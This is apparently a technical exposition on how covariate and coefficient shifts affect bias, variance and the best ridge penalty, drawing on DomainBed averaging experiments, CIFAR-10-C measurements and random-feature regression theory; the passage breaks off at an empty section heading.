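DomainBed is a benchmark of five image collections, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, or wildlife cameras at different sites. Each domain serves in turn as the target, and the networks train on the others. Ye and colleagues had earlier found that covariate shift dominates in all five. Ramé and colleagues trained 20 networks for each test and compared the network with the best in-distribution validation accuracy to averages of many networks. The 60-network average pools the runs from three splits of the data.

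| OOD accuracy (%) | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single network by ID validation | 85.9 | 78.1 | 69.4 | 50.4 | 44.3 | 65.6 |
| Predictions of 20 networks averaged | 88.1 | 78.5 | 71.7 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 67.2 |
| Weights of 20 networks averaged | 88.7 | 78.4 | 72.1 | 51.4 | 47.4 | 67.6 |
| Weights of 60 networks averaged | 89.0 | 78.6 | 72.8 | 51.9 | 47.7 | 68.0 |

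The previous best method, which averages weights from different points in a single run, had reached 66.9 per cent. Averaging raised accuracy in every collection, but lowered it in one of the four VLCS domains, from 64.4 per cent for the single network to 62.4 per cent for the 60-network average. The overall gain of 2.4 percentage points is good evidence that variance contributed to the errors. But the averaged networks still misclassified 32 per cent of the images, so the gain does not show that variance was the main cause.

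A rival explanation is that weight averaging finds flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely affect the error. Ramé and colleagues tested this with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method designed to find such regions. On the OfficeHome art images, it found regions about as flat as those found by averaging weights along a single run, but its OOD accuracy was only 63.5 per cent, against 65.0 for averaging and 62.9 for standard training. Using it in all 20 runs before averaging their weights lowered accuracy from 67.3 to 66.7 per cent. It also produced networks that differed less from one another, at least along a single run, which would raise the covariance. The variance explanation therefore accounts for results that flatness alone does not.

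*Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) lists other studies in which ensembles did better than single models under covariate shift, including one on corrupted images. It suggests that a single decision tree may learn associations that fail on the target, and that an ensemble dilutes "any one such bias". In the terms used here, such an error is variance if it differs from tree to tree. If all the trees learn the same false association, the error is bias, and adding trees does not reduce it.

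On ColoredMNIST, where colour is misleading at test time, averaging the networks' weights barely helped when Ramé and colleagues chose models using in-distribution data. Weight averaging did even worse relative to the best single network when they used validation images from the test environment instead. The best network then reached 21.5 per cent accuracy, while the weight average of all 20 stayed at 10.6 per cent and averaging their predictions gave 9.9 per cent. Most of the networks had presumably learned to rely on colour, and averaging would preserve that shared reliance.

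### Bias and variance in trained networks

Accuracy gains only hint at the sizes of the two terms. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, estimated them directly, using the small pictures in ten classes that make up the CIFAR-10 dataset. They split the 50,000 training images at random into two halves and trained a network on each. For a test image, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two networks' lists of class probabilities. The variance estimate is

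$$\widehat{\mathrm{var}}=\tfrac12\,\lVert p_1-p_2\rVert^2,$$

which is correct on average for networks trained on 25,000 images. Subtracting it from the networks' mean squared error leaves the squared bias. Suppose there are only two classes, and the networks give the correct one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their squared errors are 0.02 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.26. The variance estimate is 0.16, which leaves 0.10 for the squared bias.

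Yang and colleagues averaged the estimates over all test images and three random splits, which took six copies of a 34-layer network at each width. As a check, they estimated bias and variance from each of two parts of the data. The two bias estimates differed by about 0.6 per cent, and the two variance estimates by about 3 per cent.

They then tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and weather effects, to the CIFAR-10 test images. Both bias and variance rose, and bias accounted for most of the added error. The paper shows this as curves and doesn't give the percentage due to bias. Deeper networks had lower bias and higher variance on the corrupted images, and made fewer errors overall.

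Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, made similar measurements on adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training changes each training image, within a set radius, to increase the network's error as much as possible, and trains the network on the result. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, bias rose steadily with the radius, while variance first rose and then fell. On corrupted images, bias first fell and then rose. At small radii, both bias and variance on these images were lower than with standard training, even though bias on the ordinary images was higher.

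The effect on bias and variance depended on the type of shift. On newly collected photographs in the same ten classes, Yu and colleagues found bias and variance curves much like those for the original test images.

Both papers report early results from small images and networks trained from scratch, which may not carry over to large pretrained models. *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) provides more recent measurements of variance, using records of same-sex twins and a covariate shift created by sampling the records unevenly. It estimates variance from how much predictions spread when dropout switches off random units of the network. On the 20% of test cases that a nearest-neighbour measure marked as out-of-distribution, the variance from the encoder, which turns inputs into features, rose by about 0.004, while the variance from the final layers barely changed. Under the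 shift, the encoder's variance had a correlation of 0.89 with the prediction error. These results are consistent with variance growing away from the training data, but the experiment did not measure bias, so it cannot show whether bias or variance grew more.

### Why corrupted images raised the bias

Corrupting an image changes the input but not its label, which looks like a covariate shift. On the simple reading of the theory, variance should therefore have risen most, but that reading assumes that bias is small at every source input and that the target stays within the range of the source. The first assumption did not hold for Yang and colleagues' networks, whose bias exceeded their variance even on clean test images.

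A covariate shift can increase an existing bias by moving the inputs to where the model fits badly. Suppose the true price curves away from a straight line by $cz^2$, where $z=(x-70)/20$ is normally distributed and $c$ is a constant. With plenty of data, the fitted line has an average squared bias of $2c^2$ on the source. If the average home size rises from 70 to 90 square metres, this bias increases to $7c^2$. In the earlier example, where the relation was straight, the same shift raised the variance by only half.

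The Gaussian process behind Proposition 3 also shows how bias grows at inputs unlike any in the training data. Suppose its prediction before training is zero everywhere, and take a new input whose similarity to one training example is $s$, and to the others zero. If that example has the label 1, the average prediction at the new input is $s$. If the correct answer there is also 1, then

$$\text{squared bias}=(1-s)^2,\qquad \text{variance}=1-s^2.$$

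As $s$ falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the squared bias rises from 0.04 to 0.49 and the variance from 0.36 to 0.91. Both grow as the input moves away from the data, but the proposition covers only the variance. In the identity for OOD bias, the squared bias falls under the term for inputs never seen in training.

Classifiers may also show more bias as their errors increase because variance has a lower maximum than squared bias. With ten classes, the variance at one image cannot exceed 0.9, but the squared bias reaches 2 if every network assigns probability 1 to the same wrong class. *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (Chen, Lukasik and colleagues, 2023) measured both terms image by image in large networks on ordinary test data. Squared bias was about equal to variance on correctly classified images and larger on misclassified ones. If the same pattern holds for corrupted images, a higher error rate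 would by itself increase the share of the error due to bias.

Some of the measured bias may be noise. Yang and colleagues compare predictions with the recorded label instead of the mean label for the image, so their squared bias includes the noise term. If a picture is so blurred that it is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, the best possible prediction gives each a probability of one half. That prediction has a squared error of 0.5 whichever label is recorded, all of which is measured as bias. Corruption that destroys information would therefore raise the measured bias even for a perfect model.

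Blurred images also make it hard to tell whether the shift is purely a covariate shift. Zhao says the most common mistake in this area is naming a shift without checking that the part assumed to be stable really is. For blurred images, that check would require knowing how often sharp training images with the same pixels were cats, and there may be no such training images.

If bias accounts for most of the added error on corrupted images, averaging more networks can remove only the smaller part, which comes from variance. Changing the training data can reduce both bias and variance. Yu and colleagues also tested AugMix, which trains a network on randomly distorted and blended versions of its images. On CIFAR-10-C, bias and variance both fell steadily as the training distortions became stronger, up to the maximum AugMix allows.

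## How a shift changes the best amount of regularisation

Regularisation usually lowers variance and adds bias, so a shift that changes either can also change the best amount of regularisation. For ridge regression, theorists can calculate this change exactly.

Here $p$ is the number of inputs, $n$ is the number of training examples, and the ridge penalty, with strength $\lambda$, is added to the average squared error on those examples. If the inputs are uncorrelated with a variance of 1 and data are plentiful, the penalty divides every coefficient by $1+\lambda$. A penalty of 0.25 shrinks the coefficients to 80 per cent of their unpenalised values, and one of −0.2 enlarges them to 125 per cent. A negative penalty therefore has the opposite effect to ordinary regularisation, making predictions more extreme and raising their variance. When $p<n$, $\lambda$ can go no lower than minus the smallest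 variance of the training inputs in any direction. Below that point, no best fit exists because making the coefficients ever larger in that direction lowers the penalty term by more than it raises the squared error.

### The error of a ridge model after a shift

*Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) derives the OOD error when the inputs, the coefficients or both change. The formula is exact in the limit where the number of inputs $p$ and the number of examples $n$ grow with a fixed ratio $\phi=p/n$. The true relation need not be linear, because any non-linear part counts as noise.

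Write $\beta$ for the coefficients of the best linear predictor on the source and $\beta_T$ for those on the target. The matrices $\Sigma_S$ and $\Sigma_T$ hold the variances and covariances of the inputs, and $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_T^2$ are the noise variances. The expected squared error is $\mathcal B+\mathcal V+\mathcal I+\mathcal K$, where

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal B&=\tilde\lambda^2\,\beta^\top A\,(\Sigma_T+v\,\Sigma_S)\,A\,\beta &&\text{(shrinkage)}\\
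\mathcal V&=\sigma^2 v &&\text{(training noise)}\\
\mathcal I&=2\tilde\lambda\,\beta^\top A\,\Sigma_T(\beta_T-\beta) &&\text{(interaction)}\\
\mathcal K&=(\beta_T-\beta)^\top\Sigma_T(\beta_T-\beta)+\sigma_T^2 &&\text{(change in coefficients, plus test noise)}
\end{aligned}$$

and $A=(\Sigma_S+\tilde\lambda I)^{-1}$. The effective penalty $\tilde\lambda$ measures how strongly the fit shrinks the coefficients on average over training sets. With $\overline{\mathrm{tr}}$ for the average of a matrix's diagonal entries, $\tilde\lambda$ and the variance factor $v$ satisfy

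$$\tilde\lambda=\lambda+\phi\,\tilde\lambda\;\overline{\mathrm{tr}}[\Sigma_S A],\qquad v=\frac{\phi\,\overline{\mathrm{tr}}[\Sigma_T\Sigma_S A^2]}{1-\phi\,\overline{\mathrm{tr}}[\Sigma_S^2A^2]}.$$

The first part, $\mathcal B$, is the error that shrinkage would cause if the coefficients stayed the same. Patil and colleagues call all of it bias because they hold the training inputs fixed. If they averaged over training sets instead, the piece containing $v$ would count as variance. The second part comes from noise in the training labels. The third is the interaction between ID bias and conditional shift that appears in the general identity for OOD bias. It is negative when shrinkage moves the coefficients toward their new values. The penalty does not affect the fourth part.

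With no penalty and fewer inputs than examples, $\tilde\lambda$ is zero. Both $\mathcal B$ and $\mathcal I$ vanish, and the excess error is

$$\frac{\phi}{1-\phi}\,\sigma^2\,\overline{\mathrm{tr}}[\Sigma_T\Sigma_S^{-1}]+(\beta_T-\beta)^\top\Sigma_T(\beta_T-\beta).$$

The second term is the counterpart of $(m_T-m_S)^2$ for a model with inputs. It weights the squared change in the coefficients by the test inputs, so a change of 0.1 in one coefficient adds 0.01 to the error if that input has a test variance of 1, and 0.25 if the variance is 25. As before, more training data shrink only the first term. A covariate shift alone also affects only the first term, which doubles if the variance of every input doubles.

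### When only the inputs change

Suppose that the training inputs are uncorrelated, and that input $j$ has variance $s_j$ and coefficient $\beta_j$. With fewer inputs than examples, the expected squared error of the fitted coefficient is

$$\frac{\lambda^2\beta_j^2+\sigma^2 s_j/n}{(s_j+\lambda)^2},$$

with squared bias first in the numerator and variance second. The penalty that minimises it is $\sigma^2/(n\beta_j^2)$, whatever the variance of the input. Small coefficients need a large penalty because noise makes up more of their estimates. A single $\lambda$ has to serve all the inputs, so the best value is a compromise, and the test distribution determines how much each input counts.

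If the squared coefficients are the same on average in every direction, every direction has the same best penalty, so the test distribution doesn't affect the choice. Patil and colleagues prove this for random coefficients with no preferred direction. The best penalty is then $\phi\sigma^2/\alpha^2$, where $\alpha^2$ is the expected sum of the squared coefficients, and this does not depend on $\Sigma_T$. In this case, one can tune the penalty on source data and ignore the covariate shift. Patil and colleagues warn that real coefficients are rarely so evenly spread.

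For uneven coefficients, Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, give an equation for the best in-distribution penalty. Replacing the training variance with the test variance $t_j$ where the equation weights the errors extends it to a covariate shift:

$$\lambda=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{\sum_j w_j}{\sum_j w_j\beta_j^2},\qquad w_j=\frac{t_j\,s_j}{(s_j+\lambda)^3}.$$

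This form assumes that the test inputs are uncorrelated too. Since $\lambda$ appears on both sides, Timmermans and Alvarez start from a guess and apply the equation repeatedly. They prove that this converges when the noise is low enough.

Suppose a model has two inputs, each with a training variance of 1, with coefficients of 2 and 0.5, and is trained on 25 examples with a noise variance of 1. The best ID penalty is 0.019. If the test variance of the second input, which has the weaker effect, rises to 9, the best penalty rises to 0.064. If the test variance of the first input rises to 9 instead, the best penalty falls to 0.011. The best penalty stays positive in both cases because the equation divides one positive sum by another. Patil and colleagues prove more generally that covariate shift alone never makes a negative penalty best when there are fewer inputs than examples.

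With more inputs than examples, many sets of coefficients fit the training data exactly. When $\lambda$ is zero, the fit selects the set with the smallest norm, so it shrinks the coefficients even without a penalty. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, the fitted coefficients average $n/p$ times the true ones. At 1.5 inputs per example, they are a third too small on average. A negative penalty can undo some of this shrinkage, but it increases the variance.

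For training inputs with a variance of 1 and no correlations, Patil and colleagues' condition for the best penalty to be negative becomes

$$\beta^\top\Sigma_T\,\beta>\overline{\mathrm{tr}}[\Sigma_T]\left(\lVert\beta\rVert^2+\Big(\frac{\phi}{\phi-1}\Big)^3\sigma^2\right).$$

For the best penalty to be negative, the test inputs must vary more than average in the directions where the coefficients are large, by enough to outweigh the noise. In one of the paper's examples, neighbouring test inputs have a correlation of 0.5. The coefficients are split equally between the direction in which the test inputs vary most, with a variance of about 3, and the one in which they vary least, with a variance of about a third. At 1.5 inputs per example and a noise variance of 0.01, the left side is 0.83 and the right side 0.77, so the best penalty is negative. It would no longer be negative at a noise variance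 of 0.013, so the result is sensitive to small changes in noise, at least when the number of inputs is this close to the number of examples.

With more inputs than examples, a negative penalty can be best even without a shift, if the large coefficients belong to high-variance directions. Kobak and colleagues observed negative best penalties on real data in 2020. With fewer inputs than examples, a negative penalty is never best in-distribution and can become best only if the shift changes the coefficients.

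### When the coefficients change

Suppose there are half as many inputs as examples, and the inputs are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1 in both distributions. If the squared coefficients sum to 1 and the noise variance is 0.01, the best ID penalty is 0.005. The table shows the results of Patil and colleagues' formula for three sets of test coefficients.

| Test coefficients | Best penalty | Excess error at penalty 0.005 | Excess error at best penalty |
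|---|---|---|---|
| Half the training ones | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Unchanged | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Twice the training ones | −0.065 | 1.03 | 0.77 |

If the true coefficients halve after the shift, heavy shrinkage brings the fitted coefficients close to their new values and removes most of the error, as it did for the model that predicted a single mean. If they double, the best penalty is negative, but it removes only a quarter of the error. With unlimited data, a penalty of −0.5 would exactly double the fitted coefficients. With the finite sample here, the penalty cannot go below −0.086, and variance rises steeply as it approaches that limit. At −0.065, the fitted coefficients average only 1.19 times the training coefficients, and the ID excess error has risen from 0.01 to 0.15.

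Patil and colleagues' Theorem 5 gives a general condition for this reversal. For uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, little noise and fewer inputs than examples, the best penalty is negative if $\beta^\top\beta_T>\lVert\beta\rVert^2$. This means that the new coefficient vector's component along the old one must be longer than the old vector itself. Their example also doubles the coefficients, but with correlated inputs, and the best penalty is close to its lower limit. Noise makes a negative penalty less favourable here too. In the table's set-up, a slightly negative penalty beats no penalty after a doubling only if the squared coefficients sum to more than twice the noise variance.

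A change in direction usually has the opposite effect. If the coefficients keep their length but rotate by 60 degrees, $\beta^\top\beta_T$ falls to half of $\lVert\beta\rVert^2$, and the best penalty is 0.82, the same as when the coefficients halve. Shrinkage can't turn the estimated coefficients toward the new direction, but it makes them smaller along the old one. Shifts that disrupt the relation between inputs and label therefore call for more regularisation, and shifts that strengthen it call for less.

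Patil and colleagues also tested ridge regression on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained on 64 images with 1,000 random features and predicted the digit's value as a number from 0 to 9. They created shifts by leaving certain digits out of the test set and averaged the results over 100 training samples.

| Digits missing from the test set | Best penalty |
|---|---|
| None | 1.03 |
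| 4 | 0.48 |
| 3, 4 | 0.00 |
| 2, 3, 4 | −0.48 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.44 |

According to the caption in the paper, the best penalty becomes steadily more negative, but the appendix confirms that the last value is positive. One likely reason for the initial decline is that shrinkage pulls predictions toward the training average, which is about 4.5. Removing 4, 3 and 2 leaves digits that are farther from this average, so shrinkage adds more error. If all digits are equally common, their mean squared distance from 4.5 rises from 8.25 to 10.5. Removing 1 as well lowers it only to 10.25, too small a change to explain the best penalty's jump to 1.44. Patil and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the images of 1, on which the shifted error is relatively low, had helped to align the coefficients with the test inputs. The experiment shows that a larger shift need not move the best penalty farther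 in the same direction.

The choice of penalty also affects whether more data can increase the OOD error. Patil and colleagues prove that if $\lambda$ is always set to its best value for the test distribution, the error never rises as $n$ grows relative to $p$, whatever the shift. With a fixed penalty, it can rise even without a shift.

### When the average input changes

A penalty that causes little error on source data can cause large errors when the average input shifts. Patil and colleagues assume in their formula that inputs average zero in both distributions, but a shift in the mean acts much like an increase in variance. The error caused by a wrong coefficient depends on the average square of the input, which grows whether the inputs spread out or their average moves away from zero.

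Suppose that training data are unlimited and that the training inputs are uncorrelated, with mean zero and a variance of 1. The true relation is $f(x)=w^\top x$, and the ridge model predicts $w^\top x/(1+\lambda)$. If the test inputs keep their variances but have mean $\mu$, the excess error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(w^\top x-\frac{w^\top x}{1+\lambda}\Big)^2\right]=\Big(\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\Big)^2\Big(\lVert w\rVert^2+(w^\top\mu)^2\Big).$$

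With $\lambda=0.1$ and $\lVert w\rVert=1$, the ID excess error is 0.008. If the mean moves by 5 in the direction of $w$, the excess error rises to 0.215. Regularisation causes all of this error, since an unpenalised model would have none.

In the housing example, a penalty of 0.1 on the standardised floor area lowers the slope of 3,000 euros per square metre by an eleventh, or about 270 euros. This adds no error for a home of the average 70 square metres. For a home of 170 square metres, which is five standard deviations above the average, the predicted price is about 27,000 euros too low.

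With unlimited data there would be no reason to use a penalty. Suppose instead that there are 10 inputs, 100 examples and a noise variance of 1, and that the inputs are exactly uncorrelated in the sample. A penalty of 0.1 is then best in-distribution. The excess error, which now includes variance, depends on where the mean moves.

| Average test input | Best penalty | Excess error at 0 | Excess error at 0.1 | Excess error at best penalty |
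|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Moves by 5 along $w$ | 0.013 | 0.350 | 0.504 | 0.345 |
| Moves by 5 at right angles to $w$ | 0.35 | 0.350 | 0.298 | 0.259 |

Shifting the inputs along $w$ increases the bias from shrinkage, so the ID-optimal penalty does worse than no penalty. Shifting them at right angles to $w$ does not affect the bias, because the inputs that change have no influence on the label. It magnifies only the noise in their fitted coefficients, so more shrinkage helps. The two shifts are equally large and neither changes the true relation between inputs and label, but the best penalty is about an eighth of the ID-optimal penalty for the shift along $w$ and three and a half times the ID-optimal penalty for the shift at right angles.

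*TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same change in the inputs for a ridge model without an intercept. It retrains the model on the shifted inputs and compares the old and new models on the source. For small shifts, the weights change by an amount of order $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. In the example with unlimited data and a shift of 5 along $w$, retraining would shrink the coefficient by 0.4 per cent instead of 9, because the same penalty is small compared with an average squared input of 26. Most of the harm therefore comes from fitting the model to inputs on one scale and predicting from inputs on another.

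The training data can also come from clusters that differ in their average inputs but share the same coefficients, a case Ramchandran and Mukherjee (2026) study in *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift*. If the coefficients are random with no preferred direction, the best penalty does not depend on the cluster means, just as it did not depend on $\Sigma_T$. If the coefficients are fixed, the error depends on how the means align with them. In their simulations, the size of the means and the angle between them had almost no effect. But they drew the means at random in at least 250 dimensions, where two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the simulations hardly tested means that point along the coefficients.

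Ramchandran and Mukherjee also compare a single ridge model fitted to all the data with an average of models fitted to the separate clusters. They prove that, for two clusters with uncorrelated inputs and random coefficients, the single model has lower error when each model uses its best penalty. In simulations, the average's error was 1.06 to 1.62 times that of the single model. Splitting the data and averaging is a form of regularisation, but a tuned penalty is more effective. Patil and colleagues find that averaging many unpenalised fits to random subsamples has the same effect as a positive penalty, so it can't replace a negative one.

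### Why unfamiliar domains favoured more regularisation

Experiments on image collections point more consistently toward stronger regularisation. In *Finding lost DG*, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) trained linear classifiers on six datasets divided into domains, including four from DomainBed. The inputs were features from a pretrained image network for five datasets and raw pixels for the sixth. They tried 21 penalty strengths, from very weak to very strong. In every dataset, the penalty that gave the best accuracy on an unseen domain was stronger than the one that worked best on new images from familiar domains.

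They then chose the penalty by cross-validation, holding out either whole training domains or random images from all of them. The table gives the accuracy on a further domain not used for training or tuning. The last column shows how many times stronger the penalty was when whole domains were held out, computed from the average logarithms of the chosen penalties.

| Dataset | Accuracy, domains held out (%) | Accuracy, images held out (%) | Ratio of penalties |
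|---|---|---|---|
| RotatedMNIST | 71.6 | 71.2 | 6 |
| PACS | 74.3 | 70.6 | 27 |
| VLCS | 80.4 | 80.5 | 1.2 |
| OfficeHome | 73.6 | 73.1 | 3.4 |
| SVIRO | 97.2 | 95.3 | 100 |
| Terra Incognita | 45.4 | 38.8 | 250 |

The stronger penalty often raised accuracy, but not always. It added 6.6 percentage points on Terra Incognita, the collection of wildlife-camera pictures, but made almost no difference on VLCS. With features from a smaller network, it slightly lowered accuracy on both VLCS and OfficeHome.

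Li and colleagues explain the pattern with a bound on the error in unseen domains. They assume that the training domains and the new domain are independent draws from one population of domains. With $K$ training domains of $m$ images each, the bound is

$$\text{error on unseen domains}\le\text{training error}+2\mathcal R_{Km}+2\mathcal R_K+\text{sampling terms},$$

where $\mathcal R_k$ measures how well the models under consideration can fit random labels on $k$ cases. The usual bound for familiar data has only the $\mathcal R_{Km}$ term. For linear models with limited coefficients, $\mathcal R_k$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt k$. With three domains of 1,000 images, the domain term is therefore about 30 times the image term. Both terms fall as the penalty gets stronger, which is why Li and colleagues expected unseen domains to need a stronger one. An upper bound of this kind suggests the result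 but doesn't prove it, since the true error may lie far below the bound.

A ridge model with one input shows the mechanism more directly. Let the coefficient vary from domain to domain around an average $\bar\beta$ with variance $\tau^2$, and let the input have mean zero and a variance of 1 everywhere. A model trained on $n$ examples spread evenly over $K$ domains has these best penalties:

$$\lambda_{\text{familiar}}=\frac{\sigma^2/n}{\bar\beta^2+\tau^2/K},\qquad \lambda_{\text{unseen}}=\frac{\sigma^2/n+\tau^2/K}{\bar\beta^2}.$$

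With $\bar\beta=1$, $\tau^2=0.3$, a noise variance of 1 and 3,000 examples from three domains, the best penalty is 0.0003 for familiar domains and 0.1 for unseen ones. The average of the three domains' coefficients differs from $\bar\beta$ by chance. The model should learn this difference to predict well on those domains, but it is noise for a new domain, and adding more examples from the same three domains doesn't reduce it.

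This is consistent with the earlier result that a random shift with no preferred direction leaves the ranking of models unchanged, because that result applies when the test mean varies around the training mean. Here the training domains are themselves random draws, and a new domain varies around the population average. When $\bar\beta$ is positive, an unusually large coefficient in the training domains is therefore likely to be followed by a smaller one, and an unusually small coefficient by a larger one. The two cases do not cancel, because errors in large coefficients add more to the test error when they are carried over. On average the product of the training and test coefficients is smaller than the square of the training coefficient, which is the condition that favours shrinkage.

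Patil and colleagues' negative penalties arise when this inequality reverses, or when the inputs move toward large coefficients and the fit already shrinks too much. Either is possible in image data, but a classifier trained on a few domains is likely to pick up associations that weaken in other domains. The comparison is loose because Li and colleagues measured classification accuracy, while the ridge results concern squared error.

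Unlabeled target inputs are enough to tell whether the inputs have moved toward the larger fitted coefficients, and so whether a covariate shift calls for a weaker penalty. Detecting a change in the coefficients requires labels, either from the target or from several domains that vary in a similar way. Holding out whole domains uses the second source.

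## What larger models and more data do under shift

Besides changing the penalty, a modeller can alter bias and variance by adding parameters or training examples. Ridge regression is a poor way to study model size, because it has one coefficient per input and can only grow if the data gain inputs. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, use a model whose size can change while the data stay the same. It makes predictions from $h$ random features:

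$$\hat f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{h}\theta_k\,a\!\left(\frac{w_k^\top x}{\sqrt p}\right).$$

Each feature is a random weighted sum of the $p$ inputs passed through an activation function $a$, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The weights $w_k$ stay fixed, and ridge regression fits only the coefficients $\theta_k$. This is a neural network with one hidden layer in which only the output layer is trained.

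The inputs are normally distributed, and the label is a linear function of them plus noise. The true coefficients are random with no preferred direction. Only the variances and covariances of the inputs change at test time, so this is a covariate shift. Tripuraneni and colleagues derive the exact bias and variance in the limit where $p$, $h$ and the number of examples $n$ grow in fixed proportions. The variance here includes the spread due to the random weights. In this limit the model can learn only linear functions of the inputs, so the results don't cover larger networks' ability to learn more complicated functions.

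### Which covariate shifts are harder

A model can estimate an input's effect more precisely in directions where the training inputs vary a lot, so a shift is hard if the test inputs vary mainly in directions where the training inputs varied little. Let $s_j$ and $t_j$ be the training and test variances in direction $j$, with directions chosen so that the training inputs are uncorrelated across them. Tripuraneni and colleagues call shift A harder than shift B if the ratio of A's $t_j$ to B's never rises as $s_j$ increases, and A's total test variance is at least as large as B's.

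A covariate shift can lower a model's error as well as raise it. Suppose a third of the directions have a training variance of 2 and the rest have a variance of 0.5, so the average is 1. If the test variances are 1/3 and 4/3, the average is still 1, but the error of unpenalised linear regression is 1.83 times its ID error. If they are 8/3 and 1/6, the average is again 1, but the error is 0.67 times the ID error.

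Many pairs of shifts can't be ranked this way. In one of the paper's examples, the error curves for two unranked shifts cross as the model gains features, so which shift does more harm depends on model size. When the ranking exists and the average input variance stays the same, the harder shift always gives higher bias. It also gives higher total error if the noise variance is below a threshold, about 0.36 for ReLU features and an average input variance of 1. With more noise, the easier shift can produce so much variance that its total error is higher.

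### Why extra parameters help

Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that bias never rises as the model gains features, provided the average input variance is the same in training and test. When the model has more features than training examples and no regularization penalty, adding features also never raises the variance or the gap between the errors under a harder and an easier shift.

The table shows the errors their formulas give for the harder shift in the example above, with ReLU features, half as many inputs as examples, a noise variance of 0.1 and no penalty. The errors are in units of the signal's variance on the source.

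| Features per example | ID excess error | OOD excess error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.716 | 0.946 | 0.230 |
| 2 | 0.412 | 0.572 | 0.160 |
| 5 | 0.185 | 0.292 | 0.107 |
| Unlimited | 0.109 | 0.198 | 0.089 |

All of the improvement comes from lower variance. The squared bias is 0.054 ID and 0.118 OOD in every row, because without a penalty the bias stops falling once there are as many features as examples. The larger models are more robust in the sense that the gap between their ID and OOD error is smaller, but the ratio of OOD to ID error is higher, at 1.8 instead of 1.3.

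With more features than examples, the number of features per example, $R$, enters the error only through $1/(R-1)$. In this example,

$$E_{\text{ID}}=0.109+\frac{0.303}{R-1},\qquad E_{\text{OOD}}=0.198+\frac{0.374}{R-1}.$$

Eliminating $R$ gives $E_{\text{OOD}}\approx0.064+1.23\,E_{\text{ID}}$, so models of different sizes lie exactly on a straight line. The slope is at least 1 for a hard shift and at most 1 for an easy one. *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, a shorter version of the paper, compares this linear relationship with accuracies on two shifted ImageNet test sets, where the slopes were 1.37 and 0.95.

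The line curves strongly when there are fewer features than examples. Very small models predict values near zero for every case, so their errors are similar on both distributions. A non-zero penalty also bends the line, but only slightly in the cases the paper plots.

The result for bias can fail when the overall scale of the inputs changes. If the activation is $x\exp(-x^2)$ and the input variance falls from 1 in training to 0.25 at test, the features respond more strongly to the inputs at test. A large model then overestimates every effect, and adding features can raise its bias. This cannot happen with ReLU, because its average response to the inputs is proportional to their size.

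### Tuning the penalty on the source or the target

Without a penalty, random-feature models show the usual double-descent peak. Tripuraneni and colleagues compare two penalties for each model size, one chosen to minimise error on the original distribution and the other to minimise error on the shifted distribution.

In the paper's numerical results, the penalty tuned on the shifted distribution removed the peak, and error never rose with size. The penalty tuned on the original distribution left a peak when the shift was hard, but it was no longer at the point where the number of features equals the number of examples. The paper suggests that this remaining peak may have a different origin.

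A likely reason is that a hard shift gives more weight to directions in which the fitted coefficients are noisy, and a penalty tuned on the source does not reflect this. The target-tuned penalty was much larger than the source-tuned one for models with fewer features than examples, but the difference shrinks as models grow. With unlimited features, the best penalty is the same for every covariate shift with the same average input variance, as Patil and colleagues found for ridge regression when the true coefficients have no preferred direction.

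### When fitting the noise does little harm

An overparameterised model can fit every noisy training label and still predict well, which researchers call benign overfitting. In linear models, this requires inputs that vary a lot in a few major directions and a little in very many minor ones. The model learns the main effects from the major directions and spreads the noise over the minor ones, where it barely affects predictions for inputs similar to the training data.

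Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, work out when this survives a covariate shift. With $k$ major directions, their bound on the variance is, up to a constant,

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n}\cdot\frac1k\sum_{j\le k}\frac{t_j}{s_j}+\frac{n}{R_k}\cdot\frac{\sum_{j>k}s_jt_j}{\sum_{j>k}s_j^2}\right),$$

where $R_k$ is the effective number of minor directions. Suppose there are 10 major directions, 1,000 examples and 100,000 equally small minor directions. Without a shift, each term contributes $0.01\sigma^2$. If the test variance in the minor directions is a hundred times the training variance, the second term rises to $\sigma^2$, and the noise that the model absorbed returns in full.

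For OOD error to stay as low as ID error, the test inputs must not vary much more than the training inputs in the major directions, and their total variation in the minor directions must stay small, however it is divided among them. The true effects must also lie mainly in the major directions, since the model learns almost nothing about effects in the minor ones.

When the test inputs vary equally in all directions in the example that Tang and colleagues analyse, the OOD error of ridge regression falls no faster than $1/\sqrt n$ whatever the penalty, so a tenfold reduction takes at least a hundred times as much data. Principal component regression, which sets the coefficients of all but the major directions to zero, achieves a rate of $1/n$ if the minor directions have no true effect, but it cannot learn any effect they do have.

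More parameters can also help where overfitting is benign only in-distribution. Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study ReLU random features under a shift that adds an independent random displacement to each input. As the training set grows, ID excess error goes to zero but OOD excess error does not. Adding features or averaging independently trained models lowers the OOD error. Hao and colleagues attribute both effects to lower variance, an explanation consistent with the gains from averaging on DomainBed.

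### When more data make predictions worse

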